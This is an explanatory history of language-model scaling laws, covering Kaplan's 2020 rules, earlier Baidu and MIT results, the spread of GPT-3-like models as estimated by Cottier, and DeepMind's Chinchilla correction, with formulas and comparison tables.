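The last row describes a model slightly larger than GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the rule gives models of this size far too little text. But according to the rule's own formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the recommended size would need at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that training with a larger compute budget need not take much longer. Most of the extra text could go into larger batches, the groups of text that a model reads before each adjustment. Training steps have to follow one another, but their number would grow by only about 7 percent for ten times the compute. A laboratory with enough chips, and the software to divide the work among them, could therefore spend far more without adding years to the project.

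### What a competitor could learn

The GPT-2 paper had shown competitors that scaling up a language model could work. The scaling laws let them forecast the gains from a much larger model, and a cautious company could check OpenAI's figures by training small models of its own.

The paper also saved competitors from searching for a better design. With the number of parameters fixed, Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 percent of that of the largest GPT-2, which had 48 layers. The choice among reasonable schedules for lowering the learning rate during training also made little difference.

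This finding applied to variations on the transformer, not to every kind of network. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and these did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones. A competitor therefore still needed to use a transformer but didn't have to worry about its exact shape.

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on web pages, then also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was somewhat higher on the unfamiliar text, but it fell with model size at almost the same rate.

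kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws*, an unsigned online history, suggests that all this changed how researchers argued for large projects. Before, they could say that bigger models had been impressive. Now they could state how much a larger run should reduce the loss, and their colleagues could dispute the number. The same history warns that the curves could encourage bad habits, because a researcher can always say that a disappointing model was merely too small.

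The paper also gave a rough limit for its own predictions. Its allocation rule increases the amount of text so slowly that lack of data should eventually hold the model back. Beyond a certain point, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, so at least one of them must be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues put this point at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. A competitor who believed these estimates could expect the trend to continue for models several hundred times larger than GPT-2.

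Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory to explain their formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. A company that spent a hundred times more because of the curves was relying on a pattern that had held so far.

### Earlier results from Baidu and MIT

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published such curves before OpenAI did. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single graphics chip. For models that predict words, doubling the training text cut the loss by about 4.5 percent.

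The Baidu team had also noticed that network design mattered less than expected. Two different types of network improved at nearly the same rate as the researchers added text, and a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. They recommended testing designs on small datasets, then scaling up the designs that worked well. They also wrote that companies could use the curves to estimate how much computing power a given accuracy would require.

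Two years later, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size and data in one formula. Apart from an adjustment for very small models, it has this form:

error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the model size and c is the error that remains however large both become. The researchers, mostly at MIT, tested the formula by fitting it to small cases and predicting larger ones. On one collection of Wikipedia articles, they fitted the formula using models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the text. Their predictions for the larger cases were off by an average of 0.5 percent.

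Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed how to save compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size, so a researcher can fix the target error and solve for the combination with the smallest product. This rule for dividing a compute budget was published four months before OpenAI's, so competitors had such guidance before 2020.

Kaplan and colleagues cited both groups and described Baidu's work as perhaps the closest to their own. They added in a footnote that the MIT paper had appeared after they completed their study. That paper came out in September 2019, so OpenAI may have had its own results for about four months before publishing them.

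Some of OpenAI's staff had also worked at Baidu. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had co-authored Baidu's earlier work on speech recognition, in which errors fell as a power law with more data. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had moved to OpenAI by 2020. OpenAI's lead in this subject therefore came partly from knowledge its staff had brought with them, as well as from what Baidu had published.

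### Why the 2020 paper had more influence

No company is known to have paid for a much larger language model because of the Baidu or MIT papers. This absence is weak evidence that the papers had no effect, since companies rarely publish the reasons for their budgets. But if knowing about power laws had been enough to start a race to larger models, it should have begun in 2017.

One difference was that OpenAI tested larger models than Rosenfeld and colleagues had. GPT-3 would be about 117 times larger than OpenAI's largest test model, but more than 4,000 times larger than Rosenfeld and colleagues' largest language model, which had 41 million parameters. The Baidu team's word models were LSTMs and a related design, which were going out of use by 2020. The team often ran out of memory when training its largest models, and some results on the largest datasets deviated from the trend line.

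The practical advice differed too. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best model for ten times as much text was only about five times larger. A company that treated this as a spending plan would have concentrated on collecting text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI called for a model about five times larger with less than twice the text, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." The advice differed because the Baidu team looked for the model that best suited a given dataset, regardless of how much compute it needed. Rosenfeld and colleagues did consider compute, but a reader would have had to measure the constants for a large language model, which Kaplan and colleagues supplied.

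OpenAI soon confirmed its forecast with a very large model, GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported a compute exponent of 0.048 for GPT-3 and several smaller versions. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 10.5 percent, compared with the 10.9 percent that the January formula had predicted. Nobody had tested the Baidu or MIT formulas on a model that large.

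It is hard to separate the scaling laws paper's influence on competitors from GPT-3's, because OpenAI published the two only four months apart. kube-dojo reports that the GPT-3 paper cited the scaling laws as part of the case for training such a large model. But OpenAI would have known about the laws even if it had kept them secret, so their influence on GPT-3 shows that the discovery mattered, but not that publishing it did.

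Some companies were also building larger models without this help. Nvidia's Megatron came out before the January paper, and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model followed too soon to have been a response to it. But these companies had no published reason to expect that making models ten times larger, and then ten times larger again, would keep improving them. Cottier judged that Google and DeepMind had not realized how predictable the gains were, which suggests that they learned something new from the paper. Most plausibly, the formulas helped companies justify a large investment, and GPT-3 made the case for one hard to ignore.

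### The same pattern in images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues had guessed that the same kind of law would hold outside language. In October 2020, OpenAI published the test. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and mathematical problems generated by a program. In each case the loss followed a power law with a floor:

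L = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

Here x is compute or model size, and L_∞ is the floor, which the researchers interpreted as the randomness in the data itself. Ten times the compute cut the loss above the floor by about 28 percent for video and 21 percent for images 32 pixels across. They could not detect a floor for language, even with the results from GPT-3.

The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 for every type of data, close to the 0.73 for language. A competitor could take this as a sign that the allocation rule was general. But the same laboratory had run all the experiments with similar training methods, so a mistake in those methods could have produced similar results each time.

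The study also gave companies a reason to keep scaling after the loss had nearly reached its floor. Henighan and colleagues took image-generating models and trained them further to recognize objects. Larger models continued to do better at recognition, even at sizes where the loss at generating images had almost stopped falling.

On mathematical problems harder than those in training, larger models did better only to the extent that they were already better at the familiar kind. This was an early warning that lower loss might not bring the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but it did not contradict the main finding that more compute reliably lowered the loss.

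### Who can use the forecast

Kaplan and colleagues did not discuss in the paper whether they should publish their results. They thanked several people for discussions and comments on drafts, including Paul Christiano and Jack Clark, who were concerned with safety and policy. The case for publication depends on what outsiders can do with the formulas.

Forecasters benefited most obviously. Someone outside the industry who expects the largest training runs to grow a hundredfold can calculate that the loss will fall by about 21 percent if methods stay the same. They need an estimate of future spending but no access to the models. Without the formula, they would have to extrapolate from past test scores, which often rise unevenly and stop being useful once models approach full marks.

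Safety researchers can use the forecast to plan. If a laboratory knows roughly how good its next model will be before training starts, it can prepare tests, hire people and decide on precautions. Researchers elsewhere can study a series of small models to see whether a fault grows or shrinks with size.

The scaling laws also supported regulation based on training compute. A developer can estimate compute before a run begins, and a regulator can check it without understanding the model's design. Because scale mattered more than design, compute was a reasonable guide to which models deserved attention. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times as much as GPT-3. A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as developers get better models from the same compute.

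Critics can reply that investors and rivals use the same forecast, and may find it easier to act on. An investor can use it to judge whether the next model will be better, but a safety researcher needs to know what that model will be able to do, which the loss does not show. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability. A company can also order more chips within months, while a government may need years to pass a law.

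The objection is strong, but it depends on a lower loss being enough to attract money. Investors also want to know whether customers will pay for the improvement, which the formulas do not predict either. In January 2020 the curves were a reason for a company with a large research budget to run a bigger experiment, but a much weaker reason for anyone to expect a profit.

OpenAI could have tried to help forecasters more than rivals by publishing the compute curve and keeping the allocation rule secret. Forecasters would have lost little, since they mainly need to know what a given budget will achieve. But outsiders would have found the curve harder to check without knowing how OpenAI chose its model sizes. Secrecy would also have done little to hold back rivals, because any laboratory able to train GPT-2 could have worked out its own rule from small runs, at a tiny fraction of the cost of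 GPT-3.

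## GPT-3, 2020: a large result that others set out to match

On 28 May 2020, four months after the scaling laws paper, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Its loss fell roughly as the earlier paper's formulas had predicted. OpenAI described much of the method but did not release the model itself. Within two years, developers in five countries had trained ten more models of the same class. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the main evidence of how much OpenAI's publication helped them.

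### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it on thousands of examples. OpenAI showed that a large enough model could often do the job with a handful of examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. A user could write three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would translate the fourth without any change to its parameters. OpenAI called this few-shot learning and reported strong results in translation, question answering, unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. The scaling laws had predicted a lower loss, but not this ability.

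The result also surprised people who already knew the scaling laws. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that several earlier models, including Nvidia's and Microsoft's, had made him think the curves were starting to bend. He had expected that by 100 billion parameters, further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its performance still followed the curve. Gwern was only one reader, but he was already enthusiastic about scaling, so less convinced readers probably learned at least as much from seeing the forecast come true.

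The paper disclosed much of how GPT-3 was trained. It listed the number of layers, the learning rate and the batch size for each of eight models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It also named the sources of the training text and reported the training compute. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the full dataset, and the paper did not explain the software that divided the work among chips. From June, selected users could send text to GPT-3 and get replies through an online service, the OpenAI API.

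### Attention came in July

OpenAI wanted the paper to attract little notice. Shevlane reports that its researchers avoided hype and discussed the model's weaknesses, and the company did not publish its usual blog post for a major result. At first this worked. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 from late May until 11 July, on a scale where the busiest week scores 100.

Then people with access to the API began posting their results. Searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July, a period in which the rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Everything a competitor needed to know about the method had been public for seven weeks, but the demonstrations were much easier to appreciate than tables of test scores.

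Cottier ranked this publicity first among the factors that helped GPT-3's imitators, but his evidence was thin, and he was very uncertain whether it had influenced the plans of any particular leading developer. Researchers at Google and DeepMind read OpenAI's papers, so they would have known about GPT-3 without Twitter. Publicity more plausibly influenced executives, investors, and companies that had not been following language models closely.

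The locations of the searches loosely fit this explanation. China had the highest share of searches for GPT-3, followed by South Korea, while the United States came 17th. The next two models of GPT-3's size came from Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea. But Google Search is blocked in mainland China, so its users there were an unusual group, and two companies are too few to establish a connection.

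### Gwern's forecast that few would follow

Even after the API demonstrations, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race. He believed OpenAI's rivals had enough money but lacked conviction. In his view, Google's main AI group was too focused on practical, short-term work, and DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing one component of a brain at a time. Almost three months after the paper, he pointed out that nobody had announced a comparable new model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

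Others replied that these companies did not need to believe in a theory of intelligence to keep building larger models, because doing so was the obvious way to beat a competitor. They expected the companies to proceed one step at a time and be at most a few years behind OpenAI. Gwern answered that a few years could decide who developed the most powerful systems first.

By 2022, he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organizations had built their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google were prioritizing scaling. He thought most deep learning researchers still had no interest in it. His forecast was therefore fairly accurate about how many people would change their minds, but wrong about the companies with the most computing power.

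The evidence he had used in 2020 was also misleading. DeepMind began training Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, in November of that year but did not announce it until December 2021. An observer in early 2021 who relied on announcements alone would have concluded that no major competitor had responded.

### How Cottier studied the followers

*Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (Cottier, 2022) counts a model as "GPT-3-like" if it meets three conditions. It must be trained to predict text using at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. It must be trained on enough text to roughly follow a published scaling law. And it must be dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, which excludes models that have far more parameters but use only a few of them at a time.

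He started from an existing database of AI models and selected the language models above the compute threshold. He then added models he heard about from researchers, including Connor Leahy, who had by then co-founded EleutherAI, and consulted a list of large Chinese models. By September 2022 he had found 13 that met the definition. He studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3 itself and two attempts that had fallen short. For each he recorded details including the training compute, cost, team size and what the developer released.

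Much of this information was not public, so Cottier filled gaps with interviews, correspondence and his own estimates. He warned that the database was incomplete and that its sources were not always the most reliable available. He gave most of his estimates a 90 percent interval, a range he thought had a nine in ten chance of containing the true value. These intervals are mostly based on his own confidence rather than on repeated measurements.

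### Who matched GPT-3, and when

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 |
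| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 |

Size alone is a poor guide to which of these models matched GPT-3, as Last Week in AI pointed out in *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* in 2021. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on too little text, and Cottier counted it as a failed attempt. He was 90 percent confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3, and he estimated that Google took about 18 months to outperform it with PaLM.

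Most of these developers used OpenAI's paper mainly as a starting point and were not trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, all deliberately different from the original. Some were larger, Naver built HyperCLOVA for Korean, and AI21 gave Jurassic-1 a bigger vocabulary. A company that spends millions of dollars on a model wants it to be better or more useful than the existing one, and researchers get more credit for a new result than for a copy.

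Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience had a different aim, because they objected to only a few companies being able to study such models. BigScience was a large collaboration of academics and volunteers organized mainly by the company Hugging Face. Meta's researchers wrote that restricted access had made it harder to understand how the models worked and to fix problems such as bias. As with GPT-2, withholding the weights gave other people a reason to build a model and release it. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 researchers (200 to 3,000) were eligible for access to Meta's weights, whereas BigScience released the weights of its model, BLOOM, openly.

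### What slowed them down

Computing power was the main obstacle, and every group that succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on it. Cottier estimated that compute made up 87 percent of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a typical project, with a range of 64 to 98 percent. Collecting the text cost far less. All the successful developers he found were well-funded AI companies or groups working with one.

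EleutherAI, which lacked that money, could not get enough chips, partly because of a worldwide shortage, and finished with a 20-billion-parameter model that used about 30 percent of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, the main contributor, thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skill to train a model the size of GPT-3. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, because the team had never faced the problems that appear at that scale.

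Engineering skill was the second obstacle. A model like GPT-3 is too large for one chip's memory, so engineers must divide it among many chips and keep them all working efficiently. A researcher with experience of such projects told Cottier that a team needs enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail. Academic groups found it especially hard to hire engineers who could do this work.

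Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that a top laboratory could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 with about $2 million of compute ($0.5 million to $5 million). A team of four with two years of relevant experience between them would have needed about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), because it would waste more on inefficient training and failed runs.

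The price of the final training run also fell. Cottier put it at $12 million for GPT-3 ($5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). OPT-175B was cheaper mostly because Meta used a newer generation of Nvidia chips. A group that couldn't afford to copy GPT-3 in 2020 might have been able to two years later, even if OpenAI had published nothing more.

For a company like Meta, the delay depended mostly on when its managers decided that the project was worth doing, rather than on these obstacles. Cottier estimated that the project lasted 78 days, including 33 of training, and that another four months passed before publication. Meta must therefore have started in about October 2021, some 17 months after OpenAI's paper, though it had the money and many experienced engineers throughout that time.

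### What the missing details cost

Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's decisions about particular details had helped or delayed the groups that came after it.

| What other groups had or lacked | Who it affected | Estimated effect | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hyperparameters | Any group replicating GPT-3 | Saved 8% of compute cost | 1% to 20% |
| OpenAI's hyperparameters | EleutherAI | Saved two weeks | None to six weeks |
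| No public training code | EleutherAI | Cost two months | One to six months |
| No public training code | Meta | Cost two weeks | One to six weeks |
| No large public dataset or code to prepare one | EleutherAI | Cost four weeks | One to ten weeks |

For GPT-3, he estimated that having the hyperparameters saved about $440,000, with a very wide interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million. EleutherAI could not have afforded to search for good settings itself, so having the hyperparameters may have let it use reasonable settings instead of guessing.

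The time savings are small compared with the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. By this estimate, Meta would have finished only a few weeks earlier if OpenAI had published its code. The estimated savings for EleutherAI are larger because most of its contributors worked part-time and had less experience.

### Sponsors, tools and the diffusion cascade

Groups without enough money sometimes found a sponsor. CoreWeave, which was starting a business renting out computing power, let EleutherAI use its chips for free. In return, EleutherAI tested them and showed CoreWeave what customers would need to train large models. BigScience received computing time worth about €3 million on a French public supercomputer. Cottier thought sponsorship helped poorly funded groups more than anything else did, though so far it had only brought them to where the leaders had been in 2020.

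Free software helped rich and poor groups alike. After releasing the code for Megatron, Nvidia kept developing it as a tool called Megatron-LM. In April 2021, researchers from Nvidia and elsewhere explained how to combine three ways of dividing the work: splitting each layer of a model among several chips, putting different layers on different chips, and running several copies of the model on different text. With the right combination, engineers could use thousands of chips at once. OpenAI had to solve the same problem for GPT-3 but never published its solution.

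Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience all used Megatron-LM, and most of them combined it with DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. Black found both tools frustrating but was still glad to have them. Megatron-LM's use by companies like Meta suggests that it saved time even for experienced engineers, though nobody has measured how much.

Cottier called the way such contributions accumulate a "diffusion cascade". At first, one developer has a model and nobody else has all the knowledge or all the resources needed to build it. Other groups then publish software, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods. Each fills a gap, until someone can build a model like the one the first developer never released.

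OpenAI kept GPT-3's code, data and weights private, but within two years other groups had produced replacements for all three. Nvidia based its Megatron software on GPT-2, whose design OpenAI had published, and later extended the software to much larger models. EleutherAI, wanting to replicate GPT-3, assembled a public dataset called the Pile. Meta used Megatron to train OPT-175B on text that included part of the Pile, following the description in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It then released the weights to other researchers.

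Cottier scored the parts of the cascade for importance from one to five. He gave software tools a five and the method details accumulated in research papers a four. Smaller models and datasets each got a three. These scores are his own judgment and apply only to models like GPT-3.

To slow a cascade, a developer would have to keep its software, datasets and training methods secret as well as its weights. It would also need other companies to do the same, which would be hard to arrange. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people know how to train large models on them.

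The cascade mainly helped groups that were behind. Cottier was 90 percent confident that training code released a year or more after a model sped up the leading developers' next releases by no more than a month, since they already had their own code. He also thought OPT-175B and BLOOM had done little for progress at the frontier, although people could use them to find better prompts and fine-tuning methods. Diffusion cascades matter to anyone worried about how many groups can build powerful models, but the race between the leaders depended much more on the GPT-3 paper itself.

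### How early was GPT-3?

To judge how much GPT-3 sped up the leaders, Cottier first asked when people would have expected such a model from only the trend before May 2020. He used data from Epoch, a research organization that records the training compute of AI models, and extended several trend lines to GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Trend line | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
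| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 0.2 |
| All types of model, whole deep learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| The largest models only | 22 | 0.1 |
| All types of model, recent years only | 75 | 0.1 |

The first line rises about sixfold each year and reaches GPT-3's level in October 2021, which implies that GPT-3 was 17 months early. Cottier gave this line the most weight because it covers the right kind of model and has plenty of data. The last line is based on scattered results from a short period. The weighted average of the figures is about 25 months.

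Cottier did not trust this figure much, because the lines mostly describe average models and GPT-3 used an unusually large amount of compute. Language models that used ten times the average compute, such as Google's January 2020 chatbot Meena, were fairly common. He therefore also looked at when the main language trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was in late July 2020. By this method, GPT-3 was only two months early.

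Cottier's third estimate came from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards larger models about a year sooner. Cottier treated this as 12 months.

He gave the three estimates weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier's 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months is probably too narrow. He gave each estimate a spread of 10 months on either side, which was the standard deviation of the trend-line results after he removed the 75-month one. But in a normal distribution, one standard deviation on either side covers only about 68 percent of cases. He also combined the three spreads as if their errors were unrelated, although the first two estimates use the same data, a problem he acknowledged.

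The central figure of 11 months also depends heavily on the weights. The average trends alone give 25 months, and the comparison with expensive models alone gives two. The figure is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 came early, but much weaker evidence of how early.

### From 11 months to six

A model can be released early without speeding up other developers. Cottier thought GPT-3 was early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on compute than its rivals. To estimate how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, he started from the 11 months and adjusted that figure using what people at those companies had told him.

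Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He said that the people who worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted to use them in safety research. GPT-3, he said, then added "an organizational push". He did not make clear whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or what DeepMind staff had heard privately beforehand.

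Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, did not think GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers. She called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". She was sure someone else would eventually have built a model of that size but could not guess when. She said Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI but might not have made it a priority.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because Turc was describing what surprised researchers and Irving was describing what persuaded an organization to commit resources. A researcher may already believe that a larger model would work and still need a competitor's success to convince the people who control the budget. Turc's remark about priorities supports this reading. But each was describing only one company, and neither could say what that company's managers would have decided without GPT-3.

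Cottier lowered his estimate to six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He did so partly because of Turc's answer and partly because leading companies had become more interested in large language models since 2018, which the older trends did not fully reflect. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the companies' plans in 2020. He made the adjustment by intuition, so the six months is an informed guess.

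If the estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher in about June 2021 instead of December 2020. Cottier gave the same figure for Google, which is harder to accept because, by his own account, DeepMind had been paying closer attention to scaling than Google and was already working on it. GPT-3 should therefore have affected DeepMind's schedule less than Google's, unless Google reacted too slowly to benefit.

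Cottier used the same six months to estimate how long it would have taken anyone else to produce a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither that paper nor the scaling laws. Naver was the first other developer to announce such a model, a year after GPT-3. A year was long enough to plan and train a model from scratch, so most of the followers probably started after seeing OpenAI's result. A developer with a nearly finished rival model might have held it back to improve it, but Cottier thought this less likely than not.

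### Delay as a form of restraint

OpenAI and DeepMind both kept their models secret for longer than they needed to. Cottier's best guess was that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and needed about three months to test it and write the paper. By that estimate, the paper came out seven months after training, about four months later than necessary. He had little confidence in this figure, since OpenAI has not said when it finished training. DeepMind published its Gopher paper 12 months after training, and Cottier estimated by similar reasoning that nine of those months were unnecessary.

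If he is right about the date, OpenAI already had GPT-3 when it published the scaling laws in January 2020. It would then have known how a very large model performed, while competitors reading the paper saw a forecast based on small ones.

Concern about the effects of publication was at least part of the motive. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly for fear of speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work). The employee played down the delay's effect because it lasted only months. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm without further safety work. Cottier assumed that DeepMind had delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason, but Irving did not say so.

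A delay also helps the developer commercially, because it can work on its next model while rivals are still unaware of the last one. Both restraint and self-interest can therefore lead a developer to delay, and the length of the delay does not show which mattered more.

The main risk to a developer that delays publication is that someone else will publish first. The OpenAI employee described the wait as tense for this reason. In hindsight, the risk was small, since no comparable model appeared for another year. Cottier thought that OpenAI might have published earlier than it needed to, to be first, but he wasn't confident, and his own estimate included the possibility of a competitor reaching the same result within a month.

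Cottier thought it likely that both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models. This is plausible for GPT-3, because the paper later influenced many projects, none of which could respond to it before it appeared. But a four-month delay can have set a competitor back by four months at most, and by less if the competitor had already heard about the work. At least two people at leading laboratories told Cottier that news of unpublished models sometimes leaks between laboratories. Governments and independent researchers were less likely to hear such news. For most of 2021, they had no public evidence that DeepMind already had a better model than GPT-3.

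## Chinchilla, 2022: a correction given to every competitor

In March 2022, less than four months after announcing Gopher, DeepMind published a paper showing that Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, a model a quarter the size would have performed better if trained on about four times as much text. GPT-3 and most of the models that followed it were also too large. OpenAI's 2020 paper had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, and DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. By publishing the correction, DeepMind showed all its competitors how to train better models on the chips they already had.

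### Three estimates of the best size

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They used three methods to estimate from the results how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

In one method, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. They could then see which run reached the lowest loss for any amount of compute.

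Another approach was to fix the compute and vary the model size. At each of nine compute budgets, they trained a range of models, giving the larger ones less text so that every run used the same amount. As the models got larger, the loss fell, then rose again because the largest ones were trained on too little text. The lowest point of each curve showed the best size for that budget.

Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the runs, in much the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues had published in 2019:

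L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. With the constants in the paper, the formula is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

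The three methods gave similar answers. The best model size grew as compute to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, compared with 0.73 in OpenAI's paper, and the best amount of training text grew at about the same rate. A laboratory with ten times as much compute should therefore train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. This keeps the ratio of text to model size roughly constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

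Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules directly. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, they trained one model with 4.7 billion parameters, about the optimal size under OpenAI's rule, and one with 2.8 billion, about the optimal size under their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### A better use of GPT-3's budget

With C for training compute, the estimate of six operations per parameter for every token becomes C = 6ND. For GPT-3, this gives:

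6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 120N². With GPT-3's compute budget, N is about 51 billion parameters and D is about 1 trillion tokens.

The loss formula shows what OpenAI would have gained from this choice. The constants that DeepMind printed contain an error, so it is better to use the corrected ones from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

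L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

| | GPT-3 | Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.084 |
| Total loss | 2.009 | 1.992 |

GPT-3's shortage of training text added more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size did. Balancing the two better on the same compute budget would have lowered the total loss by less than one percent, but loss falls so slowly with scale that even this small gain would otherwise take a lot more compute. By the same formula, a well-proportioned model with 51 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of its compute budget, and it would cost less than a third as much to run.

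### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the rule on a large model, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. The three methods put the best size for that budget between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Test | What it involves | Chinchilla | Gopher |
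|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, answered from memory | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA | Guessing the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |

In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score on MMLU would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that level 15 months early. It did worse than Gopher in only four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

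Some of the improvement came from other changes DeepMind had made. It had changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and stored some numbers more precisely, and these changes also helped in tests on smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only two runs of that size, Chinchilla and Gopher. But Chinchilla, the smaller of the two, led by a wide margin, and the formula had predicted its lead.

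DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights private but published the number of layers, learning rate, batch size and training data mixture, along with a table of recommended model sizes for compute budgets far larger than anyone had at the time. A competitor planning its own model needed only the scaling rule, not the weights, and the paper noted that its methods were easy to reproduce.

### What the earlier rule cost

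GPT-3's successors had mostly added parameters without adding training text. The table below uses the corrected formula to estimate what share of each model's compute would have been enough to reach the same loss with the right ratio of parameters to text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 60% |
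| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 60% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 34% |

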